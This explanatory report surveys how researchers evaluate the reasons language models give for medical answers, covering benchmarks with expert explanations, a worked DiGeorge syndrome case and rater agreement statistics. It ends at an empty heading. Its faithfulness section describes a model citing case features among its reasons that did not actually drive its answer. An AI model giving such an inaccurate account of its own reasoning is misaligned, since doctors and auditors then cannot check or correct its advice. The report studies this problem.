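# Evaluating the explanations language models give for medical predictions

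## What is an explanation of a medical prediction, and what would make it good?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in reply to a prompt. Doctors, students and patients now ask such models medical questions, and the models can give both an answer and reasons for it. Machine-learning researchers call the answer a prediction, even when it isn't a forecast. It can be a diagnosis of an illness the patient already has, a suggestion about which test to order next, or the letter of an option on a licensing exam. In each case, someone can compare the model's answer with one from another source, such as a biopsy, a specialist panel or an examiner's key. An explanation is the text that gives reasons for the prediction, whether the model writes it before or after the answer.

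Checking a prediction can be as simple as comparing the model's answer letter with the correct one. Explanations are harder to check, partly because experts have written few that could serve as a standard, and partly because an explanation can be good in one respect and bad in another.

Interest in the reasons language models give for their answers has grown as the answers have improved. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) summarizes a study from the same year by Brodeur and colleagues, who compared a model with several hundred physicians in five experiments on diagnosis, triage, probability estimates and patient management. They also compared the model's second opinions with those of doctors in a real emergency department. The model matched or beat the physicians at text-based triage and at reasoning under uncertainty,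 though it worked only from text and could not see or examine patients.

Rao and colleagues gave 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, 29 vignettes (short written patient cases), one stage at a time. The models did best on the final diagnosis and on management, and worst on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the early findings. Every model had a failure rate above 80% on the differential and below 40% on the final diagnosis. Some of that gap probably comes from the scoring, because full credit required every correct entry and no wrong ones, which is harder to achieve for a list than for a single diagnosis. The models tested also already have successors, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones. Still, Rao and colleagues found that the models consistently settled on one diagnosis when they should have kept several open.

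Jiang and colleagues consider this the best available argument for scoring a model's reasoning as well as its answer. A simpler argument is that if a model is right nine times in ten, a doctor can't tell from the answers alone which ones are wrong.

### Answering, reasoning and explaining

What an explanation can show depends on how the model came to write it. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses three set-ups and gives each a short formula, in which X is the case with its question and options, Y is the answer and R is the reasons.

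- **Answer only (X → Y).** The model receives the case and returns a letter. There is no explanation to evaluate.
- **Reasoning, then answer (X → RY).** The model writes out step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and then answers. Chen and colleagues did this in two stages: one prompt told the model to work through all the options, and a second handed back the resulting text and asked for a letter.
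- **Explaining a supplied answer (XY\* → R).** The researchers put the correct answer, Y\*, in the prompt, and the model writes only the argument for it.

Reasoning before answering can change a model's answer. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 74% on a set of exam questions when it answered directly and 79% when it reasoned first. On harder cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, it scored 67% either way. Reasoning first therefore sometimes improves accuracy, but a higher average does not show whether the explanation for any one case lists the considerations that determined the model's answer.

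When researchers give a model an answer to explain, the explanation cannot report how the model chose the answer, because the researchers chose it. The explanation can still be true, and a student can still learn from it. Similarly, when a doctor gets an answer without an explanation from a chatbot and then asks "why?", the earlier answer becomes part of the prompt, and the model argues for it much as it would for an answer someone else had chosen.

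### A newborn with a single great vessel

An exam question that Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, use as a worked example makes the difficulties concrete. It comes from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A girl is born at 38 weeks with a small lower jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel that overrides the wall between the heart's two pumping chambers. Her mother took lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, during the pregnancy, and has a history of alcohol use disorder but is now sober. The candidate must choose what further evaluation would most likely find:

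- A. low parathyroid hormone
- B. a "double bubble" sign
- C. a deletion on the short arm of chromosome 5
- D. an elongated tricuspid valve
- E. cataracts in both eyes

Two great arteries normally leave the heart, one for the body and one for the lungs. Both form in the embryo from a single tube that divides. In truncus arteriosus, the tube fails to divide, and blood from both pumping chambers enters one common vessel above a hole in the wall between the chambers. *Simulations Predict Improved Valve Performance Without Direct Leaflet Intervention* (2026) reports that this defect accounts for 1% to 4% of congenital heart disease. Jones and Adam explain in *Evaluation and Diagnosis of the Dysmorphic Infant* that a particular birth defect can be a reason to look for a syndrome that includes it.

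The syndrome is DiGeorge syndrome, which usually results from a missing piece of chromosome 22 at position 22q11.2. The deletion disturbs a region of the embryo that forms parts of the face, palate and parathyroid glands and sends cells to the heart to help divide the great vessel. This one fault accounts for the problems with the jaw, palate and heart. It also leads to option A, because the parathyroid glands make the hormone that keeps blood calcium from falling too low. Immunodeficiency Search's *22q11.2 Deletion Syndrome* notes that patients with the deletion commonly have low calcium because these glands develop poorly. Heart surgery makes the shortage worse, and a baby with truncus arteriosus needs an operation, ideally in her first weeks, so her surgeons have a practical reason to check her calcium.

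The mention of lithium may lead the candidate to choose option D, because students have long learned to connect the drug with Ebstein's anomaly, a malformation of the tricuspid valve, which sits between the upper and lower chambers on the heart's right side. Early support for the link came from a Danish register that opened in 1968 and relied on voluntary reports from physicians, according to *Pregnancy Outcome Following In Utero Exposure to Lithium*. Such a register probably overstates the danger, since doctors have more reason to report a malformed baby than a healthy one. A later cohort study, *Lithium Use in Pregnancy and the Risk of Cardiac Malformations*, confirmed a raised risk of heart malformations, including Ebstein's anomaly, but found it smaller than earlier researchers had supposed. *Lithium During Pregnancy and Risk of Cardiovascular Malformations*, from the Center for Women's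 Mental Health, reports heart malformations in 1.15% of unexposed babies and about 1.9% of exposed babies.

Lithium is a real risk factor for Ebstein's anomaly, but it explains this baby's findings poorly. Her defect is where blood leaves the heart, not at the tricuspid valve, and Ebstein's anomaly would not explain her palate and jaw. The mother's drinking could also mislead, because alcohol can harm a fetus's face and heart, but none of the options follows from it. The remaining options point to a blocked duodenum (B), cri-du-chat syndrome (C), and infections during pregnancy such as rubella (E).

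Bolla and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose A. They do not print MedQA's official answer, but there is a solid medical case for A because no other option follows from a diagnosis that explains all three of the baby's abnormalities.

### Four qualities that come apart

In an invented example, a model correctly answers A and explains, "Lithium taken early in pregnancy stops the parathyroid glands from forming. The same toxic effect caused the cleft palate and the heart defect, so parathyroid hormone will be low." An explanation has **correctness** if its medical and other factual statements are true. This one does not, but the model would still get full marks on an exam that scores only the letter.

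The paragraph does have **plausibility**, which is how convincing an explanation is to its reader. It uses details of the case, names a mechanism and reaches the right answer. A tired junior doctor might accept it, though a geneticist would not. Another invented explanation, "Truncus, cleft, small jaw: think 22q11, hence low PTH", is medically sound, but a first-year student may find it no more persuasive than a guess. Plausibility, unlike correctness, always depends on the reader. Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering*, that a fluent explanation can score well on automatic measures of overlap with a reference text and still be incorrect or irrelevant.

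**Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reports what led the model to its answer. Bolla and colleagues credit Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg with formalizing the difference between faithful and plausible explanations in 2020. Suppose a model saw this question and its answer key during training, and retained enough to answer A. When asked for its reasons, it writes a correct and plausible paragraph about chromosome 22, but that reasoning did not produce its answer. The paragraph therefore gives the doctor no warning that the model may get the next baby's case wrong, when the findings are slightly different and the case is not in the training data.

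An explanation can also be faithful and medically bad. Suppose a model answers D and writes, "The mother took lithium, so the baby has Ebstein's anomaly." If the lithium did lead the model to that answer, the explanation is useful to a doctor, who can see that the model relied on the lithium and ignored the palate and the great vessel, and can reject the answer.

Establishing whether an explanation is faithful requires changing the input and observing how the model responds, because faithfulness concerns the model's behavior and not the medicine. When Bolla and colleagues removed the jaw and palate features from the case, GPT-4o-mini still answered A, although it had cited those features among its reasons. Jiang and colleagues limit their review to *expressed* reasoning, meaning what a response shows on the page, and treat its link to the model's internal process as a separate matter. They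 also identify a likely source of confusion in the instruments that medical schools use to grade trainees, which generally assume that a person's written reasoning is a meaningful account of their thinking. That assumption was already questionable for people, and Jiang and colleagues consider it much weaker for language models.

Finally, an explanation is **useful** if it improves what its reader decides or learns. A pediatric cardiologist who has already ordered a calcium test gains nothing from three correct, convincing and faithful sentences on DiGeorge syndrome. A student might gain a lot from the same sentences, and would learn the embryology even if it had played no part in the model's answer. An explanation can also do harm. A doctor who believes the invented story about lithium and the parathyroid glands still expects the right test result, but attributes it to a cause that seems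 to make genetic testing unnecessary. The family might then never hear about a deletion that a parent can carry and pass on to another child.

### Who asks for reasons

Clinicians deciding whether to follow a model's advice most need help telling good advice from bad. Chen and colleagues write that doctors look for explanations to understand complex cases better. Wang and colleagues suggest that a correct answer without reasons may be less useful than a slightly incomplete answer with solid reasons that a clinician can follow up. They add that clinicians and patients are more likely to trust an answer when they understand why the model gave it. But extra trust helps when the model is right and does harm when it is wrong, and people could trust the false lithium story as easily as a true account.

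For a student, correctness matters most. No patient's treatment depends on the answer, but the student may believe a false mechanism for years and is the reader least able to check whether the explanation is correct. An auditor, such as a hospital team investigating whether a model relies on a patient's race or on an irrelevant drug in the notes, needs faithfulness and can tolerate clumsy prose.

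Regulators also have an interest in whether clinicians can check a recommendation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software for health professionals is not a medical device in the United States if it meets four criteria, which the Food and Drug Administration interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29. The fourth criterion is that the developer must intend the software to let professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, what data they used and what clinical studies found, and that the output show relevant facts about the patient, including missing ones. In one of the agency's examples, software lists treatments for kidney failure and shows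 how the patient's data match the criteria in a practice guideline. In FDA's view, software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because clinicians would lack time for the review and people over-rely on automated suggestions more when they are rushed. The recommendations are not binding, and software that fails the criterion is not banned but remains subject to regulation as a device. The criterion is harder to apply to a language model that writes its own reasons. A doctor can look up the guideline behind the kidney software, but if a model's explanation is unfaithful, the doctor is reviewing something other than the basis for the recommendation. In August 2026 FDA released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, but it is not draft guidance and proposes no change of policy, as the law firm Hall Render points out in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of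 GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

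## Why are there so few expert explanations to compare against?

An obvious way to judge a model's explanation is to compare it with a reference explanation, one that a medical expert wrote for the same question. Most medical benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which researchers compare models, don't contain any. MedQA, the source of the newborn's case, has 1,273 test questions with correct answers but no explanations. MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, has another 1,871 on health subjects, also without explanations, according to *MedExQA* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Both use multiple-choice questions, which an examiner can mark with only an answer key.

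Researchers have been adding explanations since at least 2021, but they are still scarce. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a survey from April 2026, lists three key gaps in medical benchmarks, one of which is that they do little to evaluate reasoning beyond checking whether the answer is right.

### Where the existing explanations come from

Most expert explanations were written by people helping candidates pass an exam. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022), the largest collection, gathers questions from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. Its sources are official questions going back to 1991, along with websites and books of mock tests by medical professionals. The explanations average 66 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which is enough for a fact and perhaps a reason, but hardly enough to weigh alternatives. Kim and colleagues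 found that nearly half of the questions in the evaluation set have no explanation and some explanations are duplicates. Pal and colleagues scored models only on their answers.

*ExplainCPE* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) did something similar with China's licensing exam for pharmacists. Its 189 test questions come with official solutions, and the explanations for the other 7,000 or so come from the internet and exercise books. Three doctoral students with residency training checked 320 items and judged 317 of the explanations correct. Medbullets, a study website for American students, publishes practice questions with explanations that go through every option. Chen and colleagues collected 308 of these, which the site had posted openly on X between April 2022 and December 2023.

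Spain's health ministry releases each residency exam the following year, and doctors who volunteer for a project called CasiMedicos write commentaries on it. *MedExpQA* (Alonso, Oronoz and Agerri, 2024) is a benchmark built from 622 of these cases, in the original Spanish and in English, French and Italian translations. The volunteers explained as much as they thought a candidate needed, so about a fifth of the commentaries cover only the right option, while about a quarter cover every option. *CasiMedicos-Arg* (2024) adds manual annotations to the same commentaries, marking the premises, the claims, and which of them support or attack one another.

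Kim and colleagues chose fields that medical benchmarks seldom test, such as occupational therapy, and gave each question two explanations. They used free mock tests and online exams, some of which already had explanations, and human checkers confirmed that both explanations made sense and differed in style. The results suggest why covering these fields matters, since GPT-4 scored 90% or more in four of the five but only 31% in speech and language pathology. Kim and colleagues conclude that models understand that field poorly. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain the low score, because the largest models did little better in that field than the smallest.

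Other explanations began as writing for working doctors. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) runs a feature called Clinical Challenge, in which doctors describe a difficult real case, pose a question with four options, and discuss the right and wrong answers at some length. Chen and colleagues collected ten years of these. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses case reports, articles in which doctors describe one patient for their colleagues. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, turned each report into a summary of the patient, a chain of reasoning condensed from the discussion section, and the final diagnosis or treatment. The resulting benchmark, MedR-Bench, is still in use as part of *Medmarks* (May 2026), a suite of medical benchmarks.

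*MedCaseReasoning* (2025) also compares models' diagnostic reasoning with clinicians' case reports. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) object in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* that a language model generated the reasoning used as the standard. Both descriptions could be true if a model rewrote the clinicians' text as a series of steps, as GPT-4o did for MedR-Bench.

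Radiologists write explanations as part of their daily work. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) trained a model on MIMIC-NLE, a dataset whose sentences come from routine hospital reports and link a finding to its evidence on the scan, such as its location, size and severity.

Very few experts have written explanations specifically for testing or training models. *You Can Do Better! If You Elaborate the Reason When Making Prediction* (2021) describes an early Chinese dataset in which medical experts explained why the correct option was correct. To build MedThink-Bench, Zhou and colleagues took 500 hard questions from ten existing datasets, including MedQA and MedMCQA, and had physicians write out the reasoning in steps. Two physicians worked on each question independently, and a third settled any disagreement.

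| Dataset | Compiled by | Size | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | Pal and colleagues | 193,155 questions | 21 medical subjects |
| ExplainCPE | Li and colleagues | 7,556 questions | Pharmacy |
| MedExpQA | Alonso and colleagues | 622 cases in four languages | Spanish residency exam |
| MedExQA | Kim and colleagues | 965 questions, two explanations each | Biomedical engineering, laboratory science, clinical psychology, occupational therapy, speech and language pathology |
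| JAMA Clinical Challenge | Chen and colleagues | 1,524 cases | 13 fields, including ophthalmology (378 cases), dermatology (255) and psychiatry (5) |
| Medbullets | Chen and colleagues | 308 questions | Later stages of the US licensing exam |
| MedR-Bench | Qiu and colleagues | 1,453 cases | 13 body systems; 656 cases of rare disease |
| MedThink-Bench | Zhou and colleagues | 500 questions | Ten domains, from pathology to policy and ethics |

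Nearly all the available expert explanations are for exam questions or unusual patients. JAMA's editors pick cases for their difficulty, and 45% of the MedR-Bench cases involve a rare disease. Someone checking how a model explains its advice on an ordinary sore throat, or on whether to raise an antidepressant dose, would find little to compare it with.

### Why nobody has written more

Specialists' time is expensive. Zhou and colleagues say their dataset is small because expert annotation costs so much, and they consider the dataset too small for training models. For the Chinese dataset of 2021, researchers collected a further 17,629 questions that have no human-written explanations. Li and colleagues had their doctoral students check fewer than one item in twenty. Alonso and colleagues had the doctors' commentaries for free, but they still faced the cost of blanking out phrases that gave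 away the answer, such as "this option is false", in 2,488 texts, so they used GPT-4 for that.

Using a model to prepare the references saves money but introduces errors of its own, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge about their restructured cases. It may also favor some models over others. If GPT-4o picks out the reasoning steps in a discussion, a model that breaks up arguments the same way could have an advantage unrelated to medicine.

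Copyright limits what researchers can share. Chen and colleagues could not publish the JAMA cases because of the license, so they released links to the articles and a program for downloading them. Many universities pay for access to the journal, but an individual may find it costly. Qiu and colleagues avoided this by using only open-access articles, so their reference explanations are limited to what doctors published that way.

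Most of the datasets also leave out pictures. Pal and colleagues excluded questions with images or tables, and Zhou and colleagues excluded those with images. Chen and colleagues kept the questions but removed the pictures because they were testing text-only models. Ophthalmology and dermatology, where doctors diagnose largely by looking, account for 42% of their JAMA cases. The doctors who wrote the case discussions expected readers to see the photograph, so a reference explanation may rely on a detail the model never received. Many newer models can read images, but licensing remains a reason to leave them out.

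A reference also loses much of its value if the model was trained on it, and most of these explanations are on the web, where developers get training text. Chen and colleagues tested for this leakage by hiding one of the wrong options in each question and asking a model to guess it. GPT-4 succeeded in 10% of the JAMA cases and 9% of the Medbullets questions, and they concluded that there was little contamination. This is only mildly reassuring, because GPT-4's success rate was even lower on MedQA, at 6%, even though MedQA is older and has circulated widely. A test of the options also can't show whether the model was trained on the discussion that follows them.

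Qiu and colleagues relied on dates instead. They excluded case reports from before July 2024 so that the rest would be newer than the training data of two of the models they tested. The developers of the other models had not disclosed a cut-off. This precaution was sensible in early 2025, but by the time *Medmarks* included the same cases in 2026, developers could have trained newer models on them. Zhou and colleagues commissioned new explanations for old questions, so a model might have seen a question and its answer but not the physicians' reasoning. Other researchers can't use these explanations until they are public, but making them public weakens this protection too.

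Medical knowledge also changes. Wang and colleagues write that factual accuracy in medicine is sometimes a "grey area" because guidelines evolve and experts disagree. For example, doctors once advised many healthy older people to take a daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack, but now generally advise against starting it after 60. A model that contradicts an explanation from a 1990s exam may therefore be right, even if the explanation was correct at the time. Specialists have to keep rechecking the reference explanations, which takes more of their time.

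### Written after the answer

More money could solve several of these problems, but the reference explanations would still have limits. The doctors who wrote most of them were explaining an answer they already had, as a model does when researchers put the correct answer in its prompt. The experts for the Chinese set received the correct option and explained why it was correct, and the doctors who wrote up a JAMA case knew how it had turned out.

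This suits teaching, because a student benefits from a clear route to the answer without the dead ends, but it is a poor record of how anyone reached a diagnosis. For example, a published discussion may well begin with the test that confirmed the diagnosis, even if the doctor first suspected pneumonia, started antibiotics, and ordered that test only when the fever hadn't come down two days later.

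One commentary in MedExpQA covers a question from the MIR, the residency exam, about a 30-year-old man with raised, purplish-red spots on his shins and recurring blood in his urine. The candidate has to find the false statement about his condition, which the doctor writing the commentary identifies as IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease. The false statement is that patients often lose very large amounts of protein in their urine. The doctor concedes that this happens in rare cases, but adds that "in the MIR they do not ask about these rare cases". That is good advice for a candidate, but it doesn't help a doctor whose patient might be one of those cases. Elsewhere in the commentary, the doctor admits to having doubted another option and looked it up. Remarks like this are closer to a record of the doctor's thinking, but a researcher who wanted a clean standard would probably cut them.

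Knowing the answer may also distort the reasons. One of the MedThink-Bench questions describes a man who has spent a week in hospital after a stroke and develops a fever, a cough with pus, and a new shadow on his chest X-ray. The question is which microbe is most likely responsible, and the key says *Staphylococcus aureus*. The physicians' explanation has three steps:

1. His white blood cell count and his temperature suggest a bacterial infection.
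2. His symptoms, a week after admission, suggest pneumonia that he caught in the hospital.
3. *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause of early-onset hospital pneumonia in patients who are not on a ventilator.

The second step is sound. But his white cell count, 8,900, is normal, and doctors usually call hospital pneumonia early-onset only if it begins within the first four days. Perhaps the physicians looked for a rule that led to the answer in the key. A model that correctly called this late-onset pneumonia would contradict the reference.

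Case reports rarely record why doctors ordered a particular test, so Qiu and colleagues could not check how fully models explain their own choice of tests. Choosing tests was also one of the things the models did worst. Given one chance to request tests, the best of the five models asked for only 44% of those the doctors had used. Its diagnoses were right in 72% of cases when it had to request the tests itself, and in 90% when it received all the results. Those models date from around the start of 2025, and newer ones may choose better, but the doctors' reasons would still be missing from most case reports.

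The radiology sentences in MIMIC-NLE are a partial exception, since radiologists wrote them during the patient's care. But they explain what is visible on a scan, not how a doctor combined those findings with the history, examination and blood tests.

### Two good explanations of one case

A correct and complete reference can also be only one of several good explanations. In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman suddenly becomes breathless ten days after a hip replacement. Her pulse is 115, her oxygen level is low, and her left calf is swollen and painful. Her chest X-ray is clear and she isn't wheezing. Two doctors suspect a pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lung, and want a CT scan of the lung arteries.

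The first doctor writes, "She had major surgery within the past four weeks, her calf shows signs of a deep vein thrombosis, and her pulse is over 100. That makes 6 points on the Wells score, and anything over 4 means an embolism is likely enough to go straight to a scan."

The second writes, "Pneumonia, heart failure or a collapsed lung bad enough to cause this would normally show on the X-ray, and I'd expect a wheeze with asthma. Air is getting into her lungs but her oxygen is still low, so blood probably isn't reaching part of them."

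Both explanations are sound, but they share no evidence. The first doctor adds up risk factors and signs of a clot, while the second rules out other causes and reasons from how the lungs work. If the first explanation were the reference, counting how many of its steps appear in the second would give a score of zero, and comparing the wording would probably not give a much higher one.

Deciding which points every acceptable explanation must contain takes a panel of experts, but most of these datasets provide a single text that was never meant to be a list of required points. Qiu and colleagues say that case reports may leave out some steps, but that the steps they include are essential. Many doctors would probably agree that a good explanation should mention the operation, since it is such a strong clue. They might say the same about the clear X-ray, though, which the first doctor left out.

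Kayser and colleagues note that explanations are harder to evaluate than predictions because there are often several correct ways to explain a decision. A second reference explanation helps with this problem only if it contains a different argument. Kim and colleagues provided two references because the same rationale can be worded in many ways, and their checkers looked for differences in writing style. Such a pair keeps a model from losing marks for its phrasing, but probably not for making a different valid argument. The annotations in *CasiMedicos-Arg* would let researchers compare the structure of arguments as well as their wording, but still only against one commentator's argument.

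Comparing an explanation with a reference can show that a model chose the right answer for the wrong reason, which the answer key alone cannot show. One question in ExplainCPE asks which anti-nausea drug is prohibited for a 65-year-old woman having chemotherapy for breast cancer. GPT-4 chose the correct option, metoclopramide, but said the drug was contraindicated because of her age. According to the reference, it is prohibited because she has breast cancer, and Li and colleagues marked GPT-4's reason as an error.

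However, the same reference doesn't explain why breast cancer matters (metoclopramide raises the hormone prolactin, which may stimulate some breast tumors). It also wouldn't help a reader notice GPT-4's second mistake, which was to describe diphenhydramine, another of the options, as safe for older patients. Doctors try to avoid it in that age group because it can cause confusion. An explanation that differs from the reference may therefore be wrong, like GPT-4's, or correct but different, like the second doctor's, and the comparison doesn't provide the medical knowledge needed to tell which.

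Reference explanations can't show whether a model's explanation is faithful, however many there are, because a person wrote each one about a patient, usually before the model existed. The model in the newborn's case had memorized the answer. Similarly, a model trained on text about the woman with the clot could match the reference almost word for word without having reasoned that way.

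## Can clinicians tell a good explanation from a bad one?

Clinicians can apply medical knowledge that a comparison with a reference explanation lacks. A lung specialist would probably accept both explanations of the breathless woman with a suspected clot, even though they share no evidence. A doctor who treats older patients might notice that GPT-4 wrongly called diphenhydramine safe for them. Researchers therefore ask clinicians to score models' explanations. These ratings have exposed flaws that an answer key would miss, but clinicians often disagree about the same explanation.

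### How a rating study works

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate three models' replies to questions that patients had posted on an internet forum. To limit the reading, they drew a random sample of 30 posts, and each model answered all 30, giving 90 replies.

A random sample keeps researchers from picking cases that suit one model, but a small one may miss rare and serious problems. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* by sampling separately from twelve areas of nursing, including child health, mental health and palliative care. They took up to 46 vignettes from each area, 507 in all, from a collection that Kenyan nurses had written to reflect the patients they see.

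Raters shouldn't know who wrote a text, because they may score the author's reputation instead. Afolabi and colleagues hid the models' names and shuffled the three replies to each post. Shuffling matters because a mediocre reply can look worse right after an excellent one.

The physicians scored each reply from 1 to 5 for logical consistency, medical accuracy, completeness, appropriate urgency and potential harm, and answered two yes-or-no questions about errors. With five physicians and 90 replies, that came to 3,150 judgments, which helps explain why such studies are small. The lay people instead rated the advice on whether it gave clear steps to take, how easy it was to understand, and how trustworthy it sounded.

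Raters can also score an explanation by counting something. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, explain the correct answers to 30 Medbullets questions. Three raters scored each explanation. For completeness, they ticked each of the five answer options that the explanation convincingly justified as right or wrong, and the score was the number of ticks. They rated correctness and relevance from 1 to 5.

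| Quality | PaLM 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (options justified, out of 5) | 2.67 | 3.35 |
| Correctness (rating from 1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.45 |
| Relevance (rating from 1 to 5) | 4.53 | 4.61 |

GPT-4 left about a third of the options without a convincing justification, even though its prompt asked it to explain each one in detail. With 30 questions, the difference in correctness between the models is too small to show which makes fewer errors. The raters also marked specific mistakes. One rater flagged the claim that asthma increases forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Asthma usually leaves this amount unchanged or lowers it.

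Chen and colleagues recruited these raters through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and paid them $12 an hour. The raters had a master's degree or doctorate in medicine or healthcare, but probably few were practicing specialists. Chen and colleagues discarded ratings from people who had worked much faster than average.

### Agreement beyond chance

When two raters score the same explanation differently, at least one of them has made a mistake or the criterion is too vague. Researchers therefore measure agreement. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which raters agree, but it can be misleading when most of the explanations are good.

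Suppose two doctors each read the same 100 explanations and accept 90 of them:

| | Second doctor accepts | Second doctor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First doctor accepts** | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| **First doctor rejects** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two clinicians agree on 84 of the 100 explanations, about 2 more than expected by chance. If each had accepted 90 at random, they would both have accepted about 81 (0.9 × 0.9) and both rejected about 1 (0.1 × 0.1), for a total of about 82 agreements.

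Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (84 − 82) / (100 − 82), or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The low figure is fair if the purpose is to find bad explanations, because both doctors rejected only 2 of the 18 explanations that at least one of them rejected.

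Kappa can be low despite high agreement when most ratings fall into one category, so some researchers prefer other statistics. Bennett's S treats every category as equally likely, which puts chance agreement between the two doctors at 50% and gives a score of 0.68. Gwet's AC1 puts chance agreement at 18% and gives 0.80. The same 100 pairs of judgments can therefore look poor or excellent depending on the statistic, and a reader can't compare agreement in two studies without checking which one each used.

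For scores from 1 to 5, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats a four-point gap between raters as far more serious than a one-point gap. They can also use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the explanations rather than from differences between raters or random error. An ICC can describe one rater's scores or a panel's average, and it is normally higher for the average because individual errors partly cancel out.

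### How closely raters agree

Medical schools have been grading written reasoning for longer than AI researchers have. Teachers use an instrument called IDEA (interpretive summary, differential diagnosis, explanation of reasoning, and alternatives) to rate the notes that students write when they admit a patient. Jiang and colleagues report that the ICCs in its original validation were 0.53 for reporting the facts, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making. They consider these values good enough for giving students feedback, but not for high-stakes decisions.

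A later version, Revised-IDEA, reached 0.84. More concrete criteria may be part of the reason. For example, raters score the differential diagnosis by checking whether the note ranks specific diagnoses, and a broad category such as "cardiac" doesn't count as specific, according to *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*. But the two versions were tested with different raters and notes, so the wording of the criteria can't explain the whole difference.

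Jiang and colleagues caution that nobody has yet established how reliable Revised-IDEA is on text written by models. It could well be lower than on trainees' notes, which vary a lot. Some trainees leave out the differential diagnosis altogether, and any two raters will notice that. Models tend to produce a tidy summary, a ranked list and a paragraph of reasons every time, so raters have to agree on subtler differences.

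Studies of models' explanations have mostly found weak or moderate agreement between raters. One of these studies, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), had two physicians rate the same explanations in only 34 of its 207 cases.

| Study | Raters per item | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Three people with health degrees | Bennett's S | Correctness 0.60, relevance 0.65 |
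| Afolabi and colleagues | Five physicians | ICC of the panel's average | 0.49 |
| Afolabi and colleagues | Ten lay people | ICC of the panel's average | 0.50 |
| Mwaniki and colleagues | Two family physicians | Weighted kappa | −0.10 to 0.40 for models' answers, 0.07 to 0.55 for clinicians' answers |
| Jin and colleagues | Two internal medicine physicians | Cohen's kappa | Describing the image 0.47, medical knowledge 0.56, reasoning 0.70 |

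Chen and colleagues' agreement figures look better partly because they used Bennett's S, which assumes that raters use all five points on the scale equally often. The average scores were around 4.5, so the raters must have used the top of the scale most of the time and would often have agreed by chance. Chen and colleagues did not calculate agreement for completeness, the quality on which the two models differed most.

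The figure of 0.49 for the five physicians is the reliability of their average score. The standard formula for converting it to a single rater gives about 0.16, so one physician's score is a poor guide to how another would score the same reply. A doctor reading a chatbot's answer at work is usually judging it alone.

### Ranking groups and judging single explanations

The Kenyan study's overall result was clear, although its individual ratings were unreliable. Mwaniki and colleagues compared five models with 51 Kenyan medical graduates, most of them early in their careers. Six experienced family physicians, working in pairs, scored every answer on eleven criteria without knowing its source. Each pair met to settle scores that differed by more than one point, and the lower score stood when they differed by exactly one.

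The models had higher average scores than the clinicians on nine of the eleven criteria. For logical structure, the clinicians averaged 2.96 out of 5 and the models between 4.30 and 4.73. For including all critical information, the clinicians averaged 2.58 and the models between 4.16 and 4.68. Clinicians and models scored about the same on avoiding irrelevant material and avoiding demographic bias.

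Raters can disagree often and still produce a difference this large, because averaging over about 500 answers cancels much of the random error in individual scores. The kappas are low partly because the models' answers are consistent in quality. If nearly every answer deserves a 4 or a 5, raters have few real differences to agree on. The study is therefore decent evidence that the physicians preferred the models' answers overall, but much weaker evidence that a physician could pick out the one bad answer among twenty from the same model.

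Afolabi and colleagues also found clear differences between models. The physicians gave ChatGPT-5 an average of 4.03 for medical accuracy, compared with 3.65 for Claude 4.1 Opus and 3.49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap in completeness was wider, with averages of 4.19 for ChatGPT-5 and 2.98 for Gemini. The lay people rated the three almost equally trustworthy, with averages between 3.83 and 3.98.

Physicians and lay people answered different questions in the study by Afolabi and colleagues, so their ratings don't show that doctors can see differences that patients miss. The paper describes the lay ratings as showing little separation between the models, but lay ratings of whether the advice gave clear steps ranged from 4.36 for ChatGPT-5 to 3.65 for Gemini. Physicians hardly separated the models on logical consistency, where all three averages fell between 4.02 and 4.10.

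Lay people trusted Gemini's replies somewhat more when physicians found them more accurate, with a correlation of 0.47 across the 30 posts. The correlation was 0.12 for Claude and only 0.03 for ChatGPT-5. These figures are imprecise because there were so few posts, but they give little reason to think that a patient's trust is a good sign of accuracy. The models were also told to keep their replies short, so the raters were judging advice to patients more than detailed reasoning about a diagnosis.

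### Right answers with flawed reasons

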